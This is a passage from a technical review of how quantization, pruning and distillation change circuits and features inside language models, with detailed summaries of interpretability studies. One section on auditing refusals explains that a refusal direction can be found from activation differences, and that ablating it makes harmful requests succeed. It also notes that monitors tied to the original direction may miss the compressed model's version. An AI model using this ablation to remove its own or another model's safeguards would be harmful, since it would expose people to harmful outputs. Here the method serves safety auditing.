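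Pruning blurred nearly every feature that rounding blurred. In Gemma-2-2B, 49% of features fell below the cutoff after rounding to 6 bits, and 61% did after pruning that led to similar perplexity. Duan's explanation is that weak signals disappear into the noise first. At 6 bits, only 5% of the quarter of features with the lowest peak activations survived, compared with 92% of the quarter with the highest. A developer can therefore use peak activations to identify the features most at risk before compressing the model.

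None of this shows whether the blurred features matter for any behaviour. Borobia and colleagues tested that in pruned models by ablating the 100 features that survived best and the 100 that survived worst. The two groups affected the model's predictions about equally, so the number of surviving features is weak evidence about which circuits still work.

*Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* describes a more direct test, which restores chosen features to their original values. If $a_q$ is an activation in the quantized model, $f_i$ and $f_i^{\,q}$ are the strengths of feature $i$ in the original and quantized models, and $d_i$ is the feature's direction, the restored activation is

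$$a_q + \sum_{i \in S}\left(f_i - f_i^{\,q}\right) d_i ,$$

where $S$ is the set of chosen features. If $S$ is empty, the activation doesn't change, so the SAE's own errors can't affect the result. If restoring a circuit's features brings back the right answer, their blurring caused at least part of the failure. This 2026 paper applies the test to quantized activations, but a developer could use it for quantized weights as well.

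Good reconstruction by an old SAE is also a poor test of whether a compressed model still works. Borobia and colleagues pruned Gemma 3 1B with Wanda, a method that removes weights whose size multiplied by their typical input is small. At 50% sparsity, the model's perplexity rose from 64 to 34,020, which means it no longer worked. Yet an SAE for the original model still captured 97.6% of the variation in the activations, and the paper concludes that developers can go on using such SAEs at this level of pruning.

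### Lost precision and broken parts

Quantization can make a circuit less precise or stop its parts from working at all, and the two problems need different repairs. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them in four models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, that had to complete facts such as "The capital of France is".

At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B got wrong 2,116 of the 7,777 facts it had known at full precision, though the right answer usually remained among its top few choices. Zhou and colleagues copied activations from the full-precision model into an early layer of the quantized one, at the last token of the subject (for example, "France"). This made the right answer much more likely, so the later layers could still use a clean signal. The copying has to happen early because almost no computation remains by the last layer, and copying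 activations there would restore the original's answer even if most of the quantized model were broken.

At 2 bits, the same replacement had little effect. More than 30% of the gates in the MLP layers switched sign, and the most active neurons were mostly different from the original model's. Quantizing only the first two of Llama's 32 layers to 2 bits cut accuracy to 42% on facts the 4-bit model had got right.

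The 4-bit models were easier to repair. Keeping Llama's first two layers at 8 bits raised the average to only 4.25 bits per weight and recovered 68% of the lost facts. Amplifying the scores at the model's most confident layer raised recovery to 75%. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because the researchers tested only facts that the 4-bit model had got wrong, so they could not count any facts that the repair made it forget. None of the repairs worked at 2 bits, where Zhou and colleagues think retraining is necessary.

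In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared pruning and quantization in models that answer questions about images. They either removed half the weights in the image-processing parts of LLaVA-1.5-7B with Wanda or rounded those weights to 4 bits. They then measured how much each component contributed to the right answer.

They conclude that pruning keeps circuits mostly intact but rotates the features inside them, whereas quantization changes the circuits but leaves the remaining features better aligned. The evidence that quantization changes circuits more is mixed. The 25 most important components overlapped slightly more with the original model's after quantization (0.80) than after pruning (0.76), although pruning preserved their order better. The 25 least important components overlapped much less after quantization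 (0.12) than after pruning (0.44), but they contribute little to the answer, so changes among them may not matter.

The finding about features is also tentative, because the researchers learned thousands of features from fewer than a thousand images. On the three benchmarks they used, the quantized model was more accurate than the pruned one. A developer who compared the methods by circuit overlap alone could therefore choose the less accurate model.

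### Finding a circuit again after distillation

Distillation creates a new model, so a circuit's heads may have no obvious counterparts. DistilGPT-2 has six layers, half as many as GPT-2 small. Nineteen of the heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit are in layers that DistilGPT-2 doesn't have, so an auditor has to look for parts of the smaller model that do the same job.

In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) tested whether circuits survive distillation on two tasks. On indirect object identification (IOI), accuracy fell from 94.8% to 35.2%, and no head in DistilGPT-2 performed the name movers' function. Some heads' attention patterns correlated with a name mover's at up to 0.78, but those heads didn't favour the right name. The model may tend to predict the name that appears twice.

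On the Greater-Than task, DistilGPT-2 was right 87.3% of the time, compared with 94.0% for the original. A head in its fifth layer had nearly the same attention pattern as the tenth-layer head that compares years in the original, with an average correlation of 0.945. It was also among the parts that contributed most to the answer. This suggests that the comparison moved to an earlier layer. But as the IOI result shows, similar attention patterns don't prove a similar function, and the researchers did not trace the whole path from the given year to the answer.

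One suggestion is that a circuit survives if its essential steps fit into the smaller model. This is reasonable, but it doesn't clearly distinguish the two tasks. Both circuits rely on heads in the removed layers, and the IOI circuit has about four main steps, which could in principle fit in six layers.

In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) studied the same pair of models on number sequences. They ablated heads and MLP layers one at a time and kept those whose removal reduced the score gap by at least 20%. In both models, the resulting circuit preserved about 80% of the gap on its own, and removing it eliminated the model's preference for the right answer. Most of the main functions had counterparts in DistilGPT-2, but one early head that detects similar items in the sequence did not.

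Haskins and Adams report similar patterns of transfer on IOI, but Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe a complete collapse. Different prompts or different standards for matching heads might explain the disagreement. Until someone runs both methods on the same prompts, it is unclear how much of the IOI circuit survives in DistilGPT-2.

### Auditing refusals

The same checks apply to safety behaviour. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) looked for the direction in a model's activations that makes it refuse harmful requests by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. In every compressed model they tested, removing this direction made harmful requests succeed much more often, so refusal still depended on a single direction.

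But the researchers had to find the direction again in each compressed model, and its layer or token position could change. A monitor that uses the original model's direction might therefore fail on the compressed one even though the mechanism still exists. An audit should test both the original direction and the one found in the compressed model. It should also measure how often the model refuses. Refusals became much less common in the vision-language models that Elluru and colleagues pruned.

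### Using circuits to decide what to compress

A developer who knows which parts matter can try to protect them. *Task-Circuit Quantization* (2025) keeps the weights that matter for a task at higher precision and rounds the rest. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much turning off each attention head raises a task's loss, then uses these scores to choose which weights to remove. According to *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025), common methods compress the last layer and the MLP gates too heavily in reasoning models based on Llama-8B and Qwen-7B, so those are obvious parts to protect.

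The results depend on how the developer measures importance. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) tested scores based on each neuron's effect on the final answer. Pruning with these scores destroyed reasoning accuracy but hardly changed perplexity. A likely reason is that once a model has written out its reasoning, the answer is nearly certain, so removing any one neuron makes little difference. The effects of single neurons also cancelled each other out, and the measurements could not locate importance in groups smaller than about 100 neurons.

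Compression that protects the circuit for one task can also damage other abilities. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) tests the extreme case of keeping only a single task's circuit. The resulting models were much smaller and faster and often matched the original's accuracy, but each could do only its own task. A developer who guides compression with one set of tasks should therefore run the audit on others.

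### Does compression make a model easier to read?

The theory of superposition suggests that compression can make a model harder to understand, even though the compressed model has fewer parts or simpler weights. Suppose a layer uses 500 neurons for 1,000 features, or two features per neuron. If a developer removes half the neurons and retrains the model until it handles all the features again, each remaining neuron has to handle four. Narrowing the residual stream would likewise increase the interference between its features.

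This argument covers only some kinds of compression. Without retraining, the remaining neurons keep their old weights and can't take over the removed neurons' features, so the model loses those features. Quantization leaves the number of neurons unchanged, and DistilGPT-2's residual stream is as wide as GPT-2's. Even a narrower, retrained model might drop rare features instead of crowding them together.

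Few measurements test the theory. None of the compression studies above counted the edges of a circuit before and after compression at the same task accuracy. *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (Frankle and Bau, 2019) counted the units that matched a recognisable concept in ResNet-50, an image classifier. That number stayed the same until pruning had removed more than 90% of the weights, so by this measure, pruning up to that point made the network neither easier nor harder to read.

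Borobia and colleagues trained new SAEs on their pruned models. In the original Gemma 3 1B, the SAE left 37% of the variation in the activations unexplained. After Wanda pruning removed 60% of the weights, the unexplained share fell to 24% and perplexity rose from 64 to about 111,000. The activations may have become simpler because the model had stopped working. In Llama 3.2 1B, the unexplained share rose from 36% to 49% after magnitude pruning removed half the weights.

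The distillation results fit the superposition argument better. Haskins and Adams found that the smaller models relied more heavily on fewer components, and that single heads or MLP layers sometimes combined functions that were separate in the larger model. They saw the same trend comparing Llama-3.1-8B with a distilled version half its size. The distilled model's circuit would look simpler if measured by its number of heads, but some of those heads would take longer to explain.

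## Whether compression findings on small models hold for large ones

Nearly everything known about how compression affects circuits comes from models with fewer than 10 billion weights, though developers compress much larger ones. Larger models usually lose less accuracy when compressed, but in the one circuit that researchers have compared across many model sizes, larger models were worse at compensating for damage. These findings can both be true if compression does less damage to larger models in the first place.

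### How large the tested models are

Circuit studies mostly use small models, but compression research as a whole probably doesn't. The nearest thing to a count is *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (Masthan Ali, Danish and colleagues, 2026), a review of 123 studies of ways to save energy when running language models. Of these, 35 tested only models with up to 7 billion weights, 7 tested only models with 8 to 30 billion, 8 tested only larger ones, and 6 didn't give a size. The other 67 covered more than one of these ranges, so in total two-thirds of the studies (82 of 123) tested at least one model with more than 7 billion weights.

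The count doesn't show how many studies included models above 30 billion weights, since a study of a 7-billion and a 13-billion model would also count as mixed. The review covers scheduling, batching and special hardware as well as compression. A study can also include large models without compressing them. For example, *Balancing Sustainability And Performance* (2026) evaluates models with up to 123 billion weights but tests quantization and distillation only at 7 billion and below.

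Researchers who judge compression by benchmarks have worked with large models for years. In *SparseGPT* (2023), Frantar and Alistarh pruned models with about 175 billion weights. In *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026), Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues quantized models with up to 70 billion weights. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) covers models with 270 million to 27 billion weights. Some developers also release large models already compressed, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which stores most of its weights in about 4 bits each.

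Studies that look inside compressed models stop much earlier.

| Study | What the researchers examined | Largest model (weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Faumi and Sumanathilaka | Attention heads | 0.12 billion |
| Duan | Learned features | 2 billion |
| Borobia and colleagues | Learned features | 2 billion |
| Elluru and colleagues | Image-processing parts only | 7 billion |
| Haskins and Adams | Attention heads and MLP layers | 8 billion |
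| Zhou and colleagues | Recall of facts | 9 billion |
| Gupta and colleagues | Attention heads | 12 billion |

Compute is one reason for the gap. According to *PAHQ* (2025), the compute needed to run the circuit-finding algorithm ACDC grows with the square of the number of components, so running it on a model with ten times as many components would take about a hundred times as much compute.

### Larger models usually lose less accuracy

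Frantar and Alistarh found that they could remove half the weights from the largest models they tested, without retraining, and hardly raise the perplexity. Perplexity rose more in smaller models of the same family. Researchers now usually expect larger models to lose less from pruning, and recent results mostly support this.

*Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests structured pruning on Qwen3 models by removing whole attention heads and MLP neurons. The method multiplies each component's output by an adjustable number. It trains only these numbers, not the model's weights, until a chosen share of the numbers is zero. The table gives average accuracy on nine benchmarks.

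| Weights in the original model | Original | 20% of components removed | 50% of components removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 65.4% | 63.0% | 47.6% |
| 8 billion | 68.0% | 65.9% | 51.8% |
| 14 billion | 71.6% | 70.7% | 58.5% |
| 32 billion | 72.1% | 71.1% | 66.5% |

With half the components removed, the smallest model lost 17.8 percentage points and the largest lost 5.6. With 20% removed, the gap between them was much smaller, and the model with 14 billion weights did about as well as the one with 32 billion.

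The averages also hide a smaller benefit from size on mathematical word problems. Removing 20% of the components lowered the smallest model's score on MathQA, a test of such problems, by 8.1 points and the largest model's by 6.1. The largest model's average fell by only 1 point, partly because its scores on several other tests rose.

Factors other than size matter too. Huang and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B, a much older model, on seven of the same benchmarks. Removing half the components lowered its score by 10 points on average, compared with 14 for Qwen3-8B. The settings may have differed, but the comparison is a reason not to assume that a rule about size found in one model family holds in another.

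For quantization, the benefit of size depends on the number of bits. *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the accuracy of quantized Qwen3 models rises with size for most bit widths. That alone doesn't show that larger models lose less accuracy when quantized, because the accuracy of unquantized models also rises with size. The large models were usable at 3 bits, but at 2 bits even they did little better than guessing.

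The effect of size also depends on the compression method. *pQuant* (2026) describes models trained in low precision from the start, with some parts kept at higher precision. As these models got larger, their loss approached that of full-precision models and nearly matched it at 1.3 billion weights. BitNet, an earlier design that stores weights in 1 or 2 bits, showed no such improvement.

Ayadi and colleagues compared models by total storage, which is the number of weights multiplied by the bits per weight. A model with 4 billion weights at 16 bits takes as much storage as one with 16 billion at 4 bits. Accuracy rose steadily with total storage, but the models' uncertainty predicted their wrong answers best in medium-sized models at 4 bits, not in the largest models or at the highest precision. The effect of size therefore depends on what researchers measure, even when they don't look inside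 the model.

### Damage, repair and harm

None of these benchmarks separates the damage inside a model from self-repair, in which the model's other components compensate for that damage. Gupta and colleagues measured both on the IOI task in six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion weights, all trained on the same text in the same order. Every model predicted the right name on at least 99% of prompts. The average gap between the scores for the right and wrong names was also similar across models, at 4 to 5 logits (the units of a model's raw scores).

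The researchers zero-ablated the strongest retrieval heads, which promote the right name, and accounted for the change in the gap with

$$H = D - R - B - N.$$

- $D$, the deficit, is the amount that the ablated heads used to add directly to the gap.
- $R$, the release, comes from copy-suppression heads. These heads attend to the name that the model is about to predict and lower its score. When the retrieval heads stop promoting the name, the copy-suppression heads usually push it down less.
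- $B$, the backup response, is the net change in what all the other attention heads and MLP layers add to the gap.
- $N$ covers the effect of final normalization, because ablation changes its scale.
- $H$, the harm, is how far the gap finally falls.

The equation holds by definition, since $N$ is whatever remains after the other terms. It shows which parts compensated, but not why the model compensates.

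In one experiment on 2,000 new prompts, ablating some of the smallest model's best retrieval heads removed 0.797 logits from its gap. Weaker copy suppression added back 0.583, other components added 0.161, and normalization added 0.120, so the gap grew by 0.067 overall. The largest model lost a similar 0.851 logits and recovered only 0.27.

| Weights in the model | Deficit $D$ | Release $R$ | Backup $B$ | Normalization $N$ | Harm $H$ |
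|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The researchers kept the deficits similar because the same number of heads contributes different amounts in different models. The ten strongest heads contributed from 1.3 to 3.7 logits, depending on the model. In a separate comparison, the researchers estimated each model's response to a deficit of exactly 0.5 logits. The smallest model restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost. In the largest, about 0.38 logits of the deficit remained.

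### Why the smaller models recovered

Copy suppression explains much of the difference between the smallest and largest models. It lowered the gap by about 1.1 logits in the undamaged 410-million-parameter model, about 25% of the gap's final size, but by only 0.2 logits, or 5%, in the 12-billion-parameter model. The gap can therefore grow much more in the smaller model when suppression of the right name weakens.

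Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models overshoot. They converted the residual stream into token scores after each layer and measured the gap between the right name and the wrong one. In the four smaller models, the gap rose above its final value and then fell, while in the two largest it was highest at the output. Small models might therefore need suppression to correct an exaggerated preference, while larger models might not. Suppression and overshoot also tended to develop together during training, but that doesn't prove that one caused the other. The overshoot disappeared when the researchers compared the right name with the average of all other tokens instead of with the wrong name.

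Copy suppression can't explain the whole pattern, because in the models with 1 and 1.4 billion weights it contributed almost nothing and other attention heads did nearly all the repair. The three smaller models recovered everything, while the three larger ones recovered between 32% and 46%, so recovery did not decline steadily with size. With only one trained model at each size, we can't tell whether repair fades gradually or drops somewhere between 1.4 and 2.8 billion weights.

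The larger models still had backup heads. When the researchers held these heads' outputs at their normal values, so that they could not respond to the damage, the harm in the 12-billion-parameter model increased by 0.30 logits, even though the net response of all its remaining attention heads was only 0.07. When the researchers also stopped the copy-suppression heads from responding, the harm reached 1.02 logits, more than the ablated heads had originally contributed. The net response may have been small because some heads compensated while others increased the harm, but the researchers did not test this.

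Copy suppression followed a similar trend in OPT, another family of models. As model size increased from 125 million to 6.7 billion weights, the release of suppression offset less and less of a 0.5-logit deficit. In the largest OPT model tested, suppression became slightly stronger after the damage.

### From ablation to compression

Zeroing a head is more drastic than compressing it, so the researchers repeated the measurements with quantization and pruning. They rounded the weights of retrieval heads to 4 bits, choosing the number of heads that brought the deficit closest to 0.5 logits. In Pythia, the share of the deficit that remained as harm rose from 55% in the smallest model to 91% in the largest, though not steadily. In OPT, it rose from 41% to 98%.

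The pruning experiments removed half of all attention heads at random, sparing the copy-suppression heads. They also tested "unlucky" selections, found by searching up to 200,000 random ones for those that removed as many of the top ten retrieval heads as possible. After unlucky pruning, larger models repaired less of the damage. After typical random pruning, average repair was close to zero and showed no clear trend with model size. The pruning results support the main finding only when pruning happens to damage the circuit heavily.

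These experiments are still quite different from ordinary compression. The researchers quantized only selected heads and stored the rounded weights at full precision instead of running the model on low-precision hardware. They also protected the copy-suppression heads, which a developer's compression method would not do. If compression damaged those heads too, the amount of repair could change, especially in a small model that depends on them. The experiments also used older model families, Pythia and OPT, and a single simple task, IOI.

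The more basic limitation is that the researchers set the damage to be about equal at every model size. This is the right way to compare repair, but it can't show how much damage the same compression would do to each model. The evidence therefore doesn't fully support the paper's subtitle, *Why Compression Hurts More as Language Models Scale*.

### How both findings can be true

The harm from compression depends on how much damage it does and what share of that damage the model repairs. After ablation of the ten strongest retrieval heads in each model, the 410-million-parameter model repaired about 80% of the deficit and the 12-billion-parameter model about 29%. If those shares also applied to compression, 20% of the damage would remain in the small model and 71% in the large one. The large model would still end up with less damage if compression initially did less than about 28% as much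 damage to its circuit as to the small model's.

For example, suppose 4-bit quantization removed 1 logit from the small model's retrieval heads and 0.2 from the large model's. The harm would be 0.20 logits in the small model and 0.14 in the large one. If the large model's heads lost 0.5 logits instead, its harm would be 0.36 logits, more than the small model's.

Nobody has measured these deficits for whole-model compression across sizes. Careful 4-bit rounding may do little damage in some models. In the Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, the most harmful setting, which rounded 170 heads, removed less than half a logit. The loss also stayed below half a logit in the 1.4-billion model, but it reached at least half a logit in the two largest models, so these results don't show that damage shrinks with size.

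Benchmarks could also miss the harm. The 12-billion-parameter model started with an average gap of 4.3 logits, so losing 0.58 would still leave the right name far ahead on a typical prompt, and the score on a test that counts right answers would barely change. Because benchmark scores average over many abilities, a large model could also do well overall while one circuit was badly damaged, much as Qwen3's MathQA scores fell.

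An experiment could settle whether these findings hold for large models by applying the same standard quantizer to every weight matrix in models of several sizes, then measuring the deficit and the harm to a few known circuits. Until then, a developer can't assume a circuit that survives compression in a small model will survive it in a larger one.

### Why less repair could help with reading circuits

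Self-repair is a problem for anyone who uses ablation to find circuits, because ablation measures only the effect that remains after other components compensate, not how much the ablated component had contributed. In the 410-million-parameter model, the ablated retrieval heads had contributed 0.80 logits, yet removing them made the gap slightly larger. A researcher who looked only at the output might have concluded that these heads did nothing useful. In the 12-billion-parameter model, removing a similar contribution caused a drop of 0.58 logits, which would be hard to miss. So ablation may measure a component's contribution more accurately in larger models, at least for this task.

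That doesn't make the circuit simpler, since by the same criterion the researchers identified 98 retrieval heads in the smallest model and 389 in the largest. They also selected the backup heads that accounted for 90% of the attention heads' positive response to damage, and found 9 in the smallest model and 34 in the largest. A clear drop after ablation shows that the ablated heads matter, but the size of the drop combines their own contribution with the reactions of many other heads. To separate the two, researchers need to measure each head's direct contribution and repeat the ablation with the other heads held at their normal outputs.

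## Finding circuits of heads and layers as models grow

Researchers developed most circuit-finding methods on GPT-2 small and models of similar size. The same methods can find the heads and MLP layers behind a simple behaviour in models hundreds of times larger. Working out what those parts compute has been much harder.

### Multiple choice in a 70-billion-weight model

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the first large test in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023). They studied how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, answers multiple-choice questions on six topics from MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions with options labelled A to D. The model has to work out which option is right and then output its letter, and they examined only how it gets from the option to the letter.

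Researchers could not have studied how a model answers multiple-choice questions in a small model. The 7-billion-weight version of Chinchilla picked the right letter 26% of the time, about the same as guessing, while the largest version was right 68% of the time. The smaller model failed even when the question only asked which option matched a given word.

The researchers calculated how much each of Chinchilla's 5,120 heads and 80 MLP layers added directly to the correct letter's score. 45 of them, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers, supplied 80% of the positive contributions. To check that these parts mattered, they used activation patching, which copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another. When they copied the outputs of all 45 parts from a question whose answer was, say, C into a run on a different question, the model mostly answered C.

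The most useful heads were the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the last token to the label of the right option and copy its letter to the output. Each label comes before its option's text, and attention only covers earlier tokens, so the label can't encode whether that text is correct. Lieberum and colleagues found earlier heads that attend to the text of the right option and carry information about it to the last token. These heads probably supply the missing information, which the correct letter heads use to find the matching label.

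Other heads attended equally to all four labels, or mainly to one letter regardless of the answer. Most of the 13 MLP layers strongly favoured one or two letters. So the model's good accuracy came partly from components that could not have solved the task alone.

### What the correct letter heads represent

A head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and copies a value from the tokens that match best. In the correct letter heads, the researchers reduced the part of the queries and keys that varied between answers to three dimensions without hurting performance. The keys for the four labels formed the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query for each right answer pointed towards the matching corner.

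This suggested that the heads represent a label's position in a list, such as "second item". If so, the three dimensions should work just as well with other labels. They still worked when the researchers changed the punctuation between options. But with random capitals such as O, E, B and P as labels, they recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the digits 1 to 4, the whole model did poorly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads therefore use something like list position, mixed with something specific to the letters A to D.

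Lieberum and colleagues wrote a short program to describe the heads, but they warn that its variable names are only approximately right. The program wouldn't reliably predict what the model does with unusual labels such as 1, 2, C and D. They also left most of the earlier part of the circuit unexplored. Because they treated each MLP layer as a single node, their 45-node description is much coarser than that of the string-closing circuit in a weight-sparse model, which consists of 12 neurons and channels.

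### The same steps in different heads

Researchers can also study large models by checking whether findings from small ones still apply. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, at many points during training on 300 billion tokens. The nodes in these circuits were attention heads and whole MLP layers.

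They used four tasks: IOI, year completion, matching a pronoun to a name, and matching a verb to its subject. They used gradients to estimate the importance of all connections at once instead of testing each one separately. The number of passes through the model then doesn't grow with the model's size, though the estimates are less accurate than direct tests. They searched sets of up to 5% of all connections and kept the smallest one that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

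Individual heads changed function during training. In Pythia-160M, one head started copying the right name after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped after about 30 billion. Another head that predicted the next item in a sequence lost this function late in training, just as a different head gained it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed steady throughout.

The steps of the IOI circuit also stayed largely the same. Some heads detect that a name has appeared twice, others use this to steer attention away from that name, and the last group copies the remaining name or suppresses the repeated one. Tigges and colleagues measured the share of the relevant effect that passed through each step. It was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, both during training and across models from 160 million to 2.8 billion weights.

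This is encouraging for anyone who studies small models to learn about large ones, but researchers disagree on some details. Tigges and colleagues report that the suppression heads help Pythia by lowering the wrong name's score. Gupta and colleagues, whose work on self-repair also used Pythia, found that such heads lowered the right name's score on balance. The two teams selected heads differently, which might explain the conflicting results.

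Larger models also had larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of nodes in the circuit ranged from 0.6 for pronouns to 0.9 for years, although with so few model sizes the lower figure is weak evidence. All the models shared one architecture and one set of training data, and even the smaller ones could do the tasks. A harder task might allow several algorithms, and large and small models might use different ones. Tigges and colleagues tested the behaviour of models with 6.9 and 12 billion weights but did not look for their circuits, because that would have taken too much compute.

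### Sharing keys and values

Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that circuits needn't grow with model size, because a common way of saving memory concentrates them in fewer heads. If circuits always grew with model size, large models would be harder to interpret however good the methods were.

When a model writes text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to compute them again. In ordinary multi-head attention, each head has its own. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values but keep separate queries. If $r$ heads share a set, head $i$ computes

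$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_i K_g^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V_g, \qquad g = \lfloor i/r \rfloor,$$

where $Q_i$ holds the head's own queries, $K_g$ and $V_g$ are the keys and values of its group, and $d$ is the length of a query. The heads in a group can still attend to different tokens, because their queries differ.

Qwen2.5-1.5B uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. Each of its 28 layers has 12 query heads but only two sets of keys and values. With 128 numbers in each key and value, the model stores 14,336 numbers per token, instead of the 86,016 it would store if every query head had its own set. According to *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026), nearly all recent open models use grouped-query attention. If this sharing also made circuits smaller, developers would have made their models easier to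 interpret without intending to.

Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use ordinary attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped attention. The tasks were IOI, induction, and recalling facts such as the capital of France. In the induction task, the model sees a random sequence containing "A B" and has to predict B when A appears again. For each task, Venkatesh ablated heads one after another until performance had fallen by 80%. The table shows how many ablations this took. Its fact-recall results use facts that all three models in a family knew.

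| Model | Attention | IOI | Induction | Shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Ordinary | 5 | More than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Ordinary | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Ordinary | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Grouped | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Grouped | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Grouped | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Taken at face value, the difference is enormous, and it doesn't depend on size. Even the largest Qwen2.5 model needed fewer ablations than the smallest Pythia model. (For the smallest Qwen2.5 model on facts, the paper's text says eight ablations where its table says one.)

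### What the ablation counts compare

An ablation removes more in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia, because it removes a set of values shared by six or seven query heads and so silences all of them. The paper doesn't report how the six ablations for induction were distributed across these groups. If they hit six different groups, they silenced 36 of the 336 query heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, or 11%. The 22 ablations in Pythia-1.4B silenced 6% of its 384 heads. For the largest models, the shares would be 5% in Qwen2.5 and 3% in Pythia. By this count, induction might be no more concentrated in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia.

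The same adjustment can't explain the gap on facts, where the count was 50 heads in Pythia-1.4B and six in Qwen2.5-1.5B. But the counts for facts depend heavily on which facts are tested. When Venkatesh used all the facts that Pythia-6.9B knew, instead of the 84 that all three Pythia models knew, the number of ablations fell from 93 to 4. The Qwen2.5 models were tested on 230 shared facts, and their prompts used a question-and-answer format that the Pythia prompts didn't.

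The IOI results are also hard to interpret. Gupta and colleagues measured an average gap of 4 to 5 logits between the right and wrong names in their Pythia models. Venkatesh's gaps for the two larger Pythia models were only 0.41 and 0.55, so an 80% fall was a change of less than half a logit. Chance differences in training can matter too. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined five versions of GPT-2 small that differed only in their random seeds, and by its measure some used two heads for IOI and others three. A difference between one ablation and two or three is therefore weak evidence.

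*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) provides independent evidence that induction is spread widely in Pythia. Ablating the five clearest induction heads in each of several models removed between 4% and 64% of the benefit from repeated text. In Pythia-2.8B, removing a connected group of 443 of the 1,024 heads eliminated 97% of the benefit, while removing 443 of the other heads eliminated 3%. This supports the Pythia half of Venkatesh's comparison, but it doesn't show that grouped attention would have changed the result.

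Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, vocabulary and training procedure. Venkatesh acknowledges this and says that isolating the effect of grouped attention would require matched models trained with and without it. No one seems to have run that experiment or replicated the original comparison yet.

### A circuit, or the model's ability to read its input?

In Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, the most important heads for IOI and for facts belong to the same group in the first layer, layer 0. After the ablation, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered under 2% of the facts correctly, and on IOI it favoured the wrong name. Venkatesh describes this as a single bottleneck that appears between 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights.

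IOI and factual recall probably don't share a small circuit, since IOI depends on names in the prompt and factual recall depends on knowledge stored in the weights. A layer-0 head takes only the tokens themselves as input, so it could detect that a name occurs twice, but it can't retrieve a capital city. A simpler explanation is that the ablation damages something every task needs.

Earlier work makes this plausible. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) found that models are extremely sensitive to the removal of their first layer, and concluded that this layer acts more like an extension of the input than an ordinary layer. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) studied how twelve models assemble words from several tokens. In a very early layer, a few heads pass information from the preceding token to the word's last token, and the MLP combines the two. Without this step, a model would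 struggle with almost any text.

As a control, Venkatesh ablated randomly chosen heads in the middle layers, which did no harm. This shows that zeroing values doesn't always break the model, but it doesn't test whether the layer-0 group is specific to these tasks. Measuring perplexity on ordinary text with the group ablated would help test that, but the paper doesn't report it. If perplexity rose sharply, the ablation would have disabled the model generally rather than a circuit for these tasks.

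Venkatesh suggests that grouped attention would help with safety monitoring because the same head stays important across easy and hard inputs. But a head that every input needs would also stay important across both, and monitoring it would reveal little about any particular behaviour.

Activation patching gives different results for IOI because it only detects parts whose output changes with the answer. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, patched 364 heads and MLP layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a version of the same model trained to follow instructions. The search produced a circuit of up to six parts for each of five pairs of names. One head in layer 25 appeared in all five circuits, and one in layer 19 appeared in four. The other 16 selected parts each appeared in at most three.

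These late heads look more like the name movers of GPT-2 small than like a bottleneck at the input. But this rests on only five pairs, and the circuits were not always necessary. For the names Anna and Mike, patching the six parts fully restored the right preference, but zeroing them left 76% of the difference between the two prompts. *Beyond Importance* (2026) gives a more systematic way to separate components that carry information about the answer from those whose removal only degrades the computation.

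Other models with grouped attention don't show circuits of one or two heads either. Wessel (2026) studied three such models with 2 to 8 billion weights in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*. In Gemma 2-2B, the later stages of one circuit included 16 query heads. The task was different from Venkatesh's, so this doesn't refute that result, but it counts against a general rule that models with grouped attention have circuits of one or two heads.

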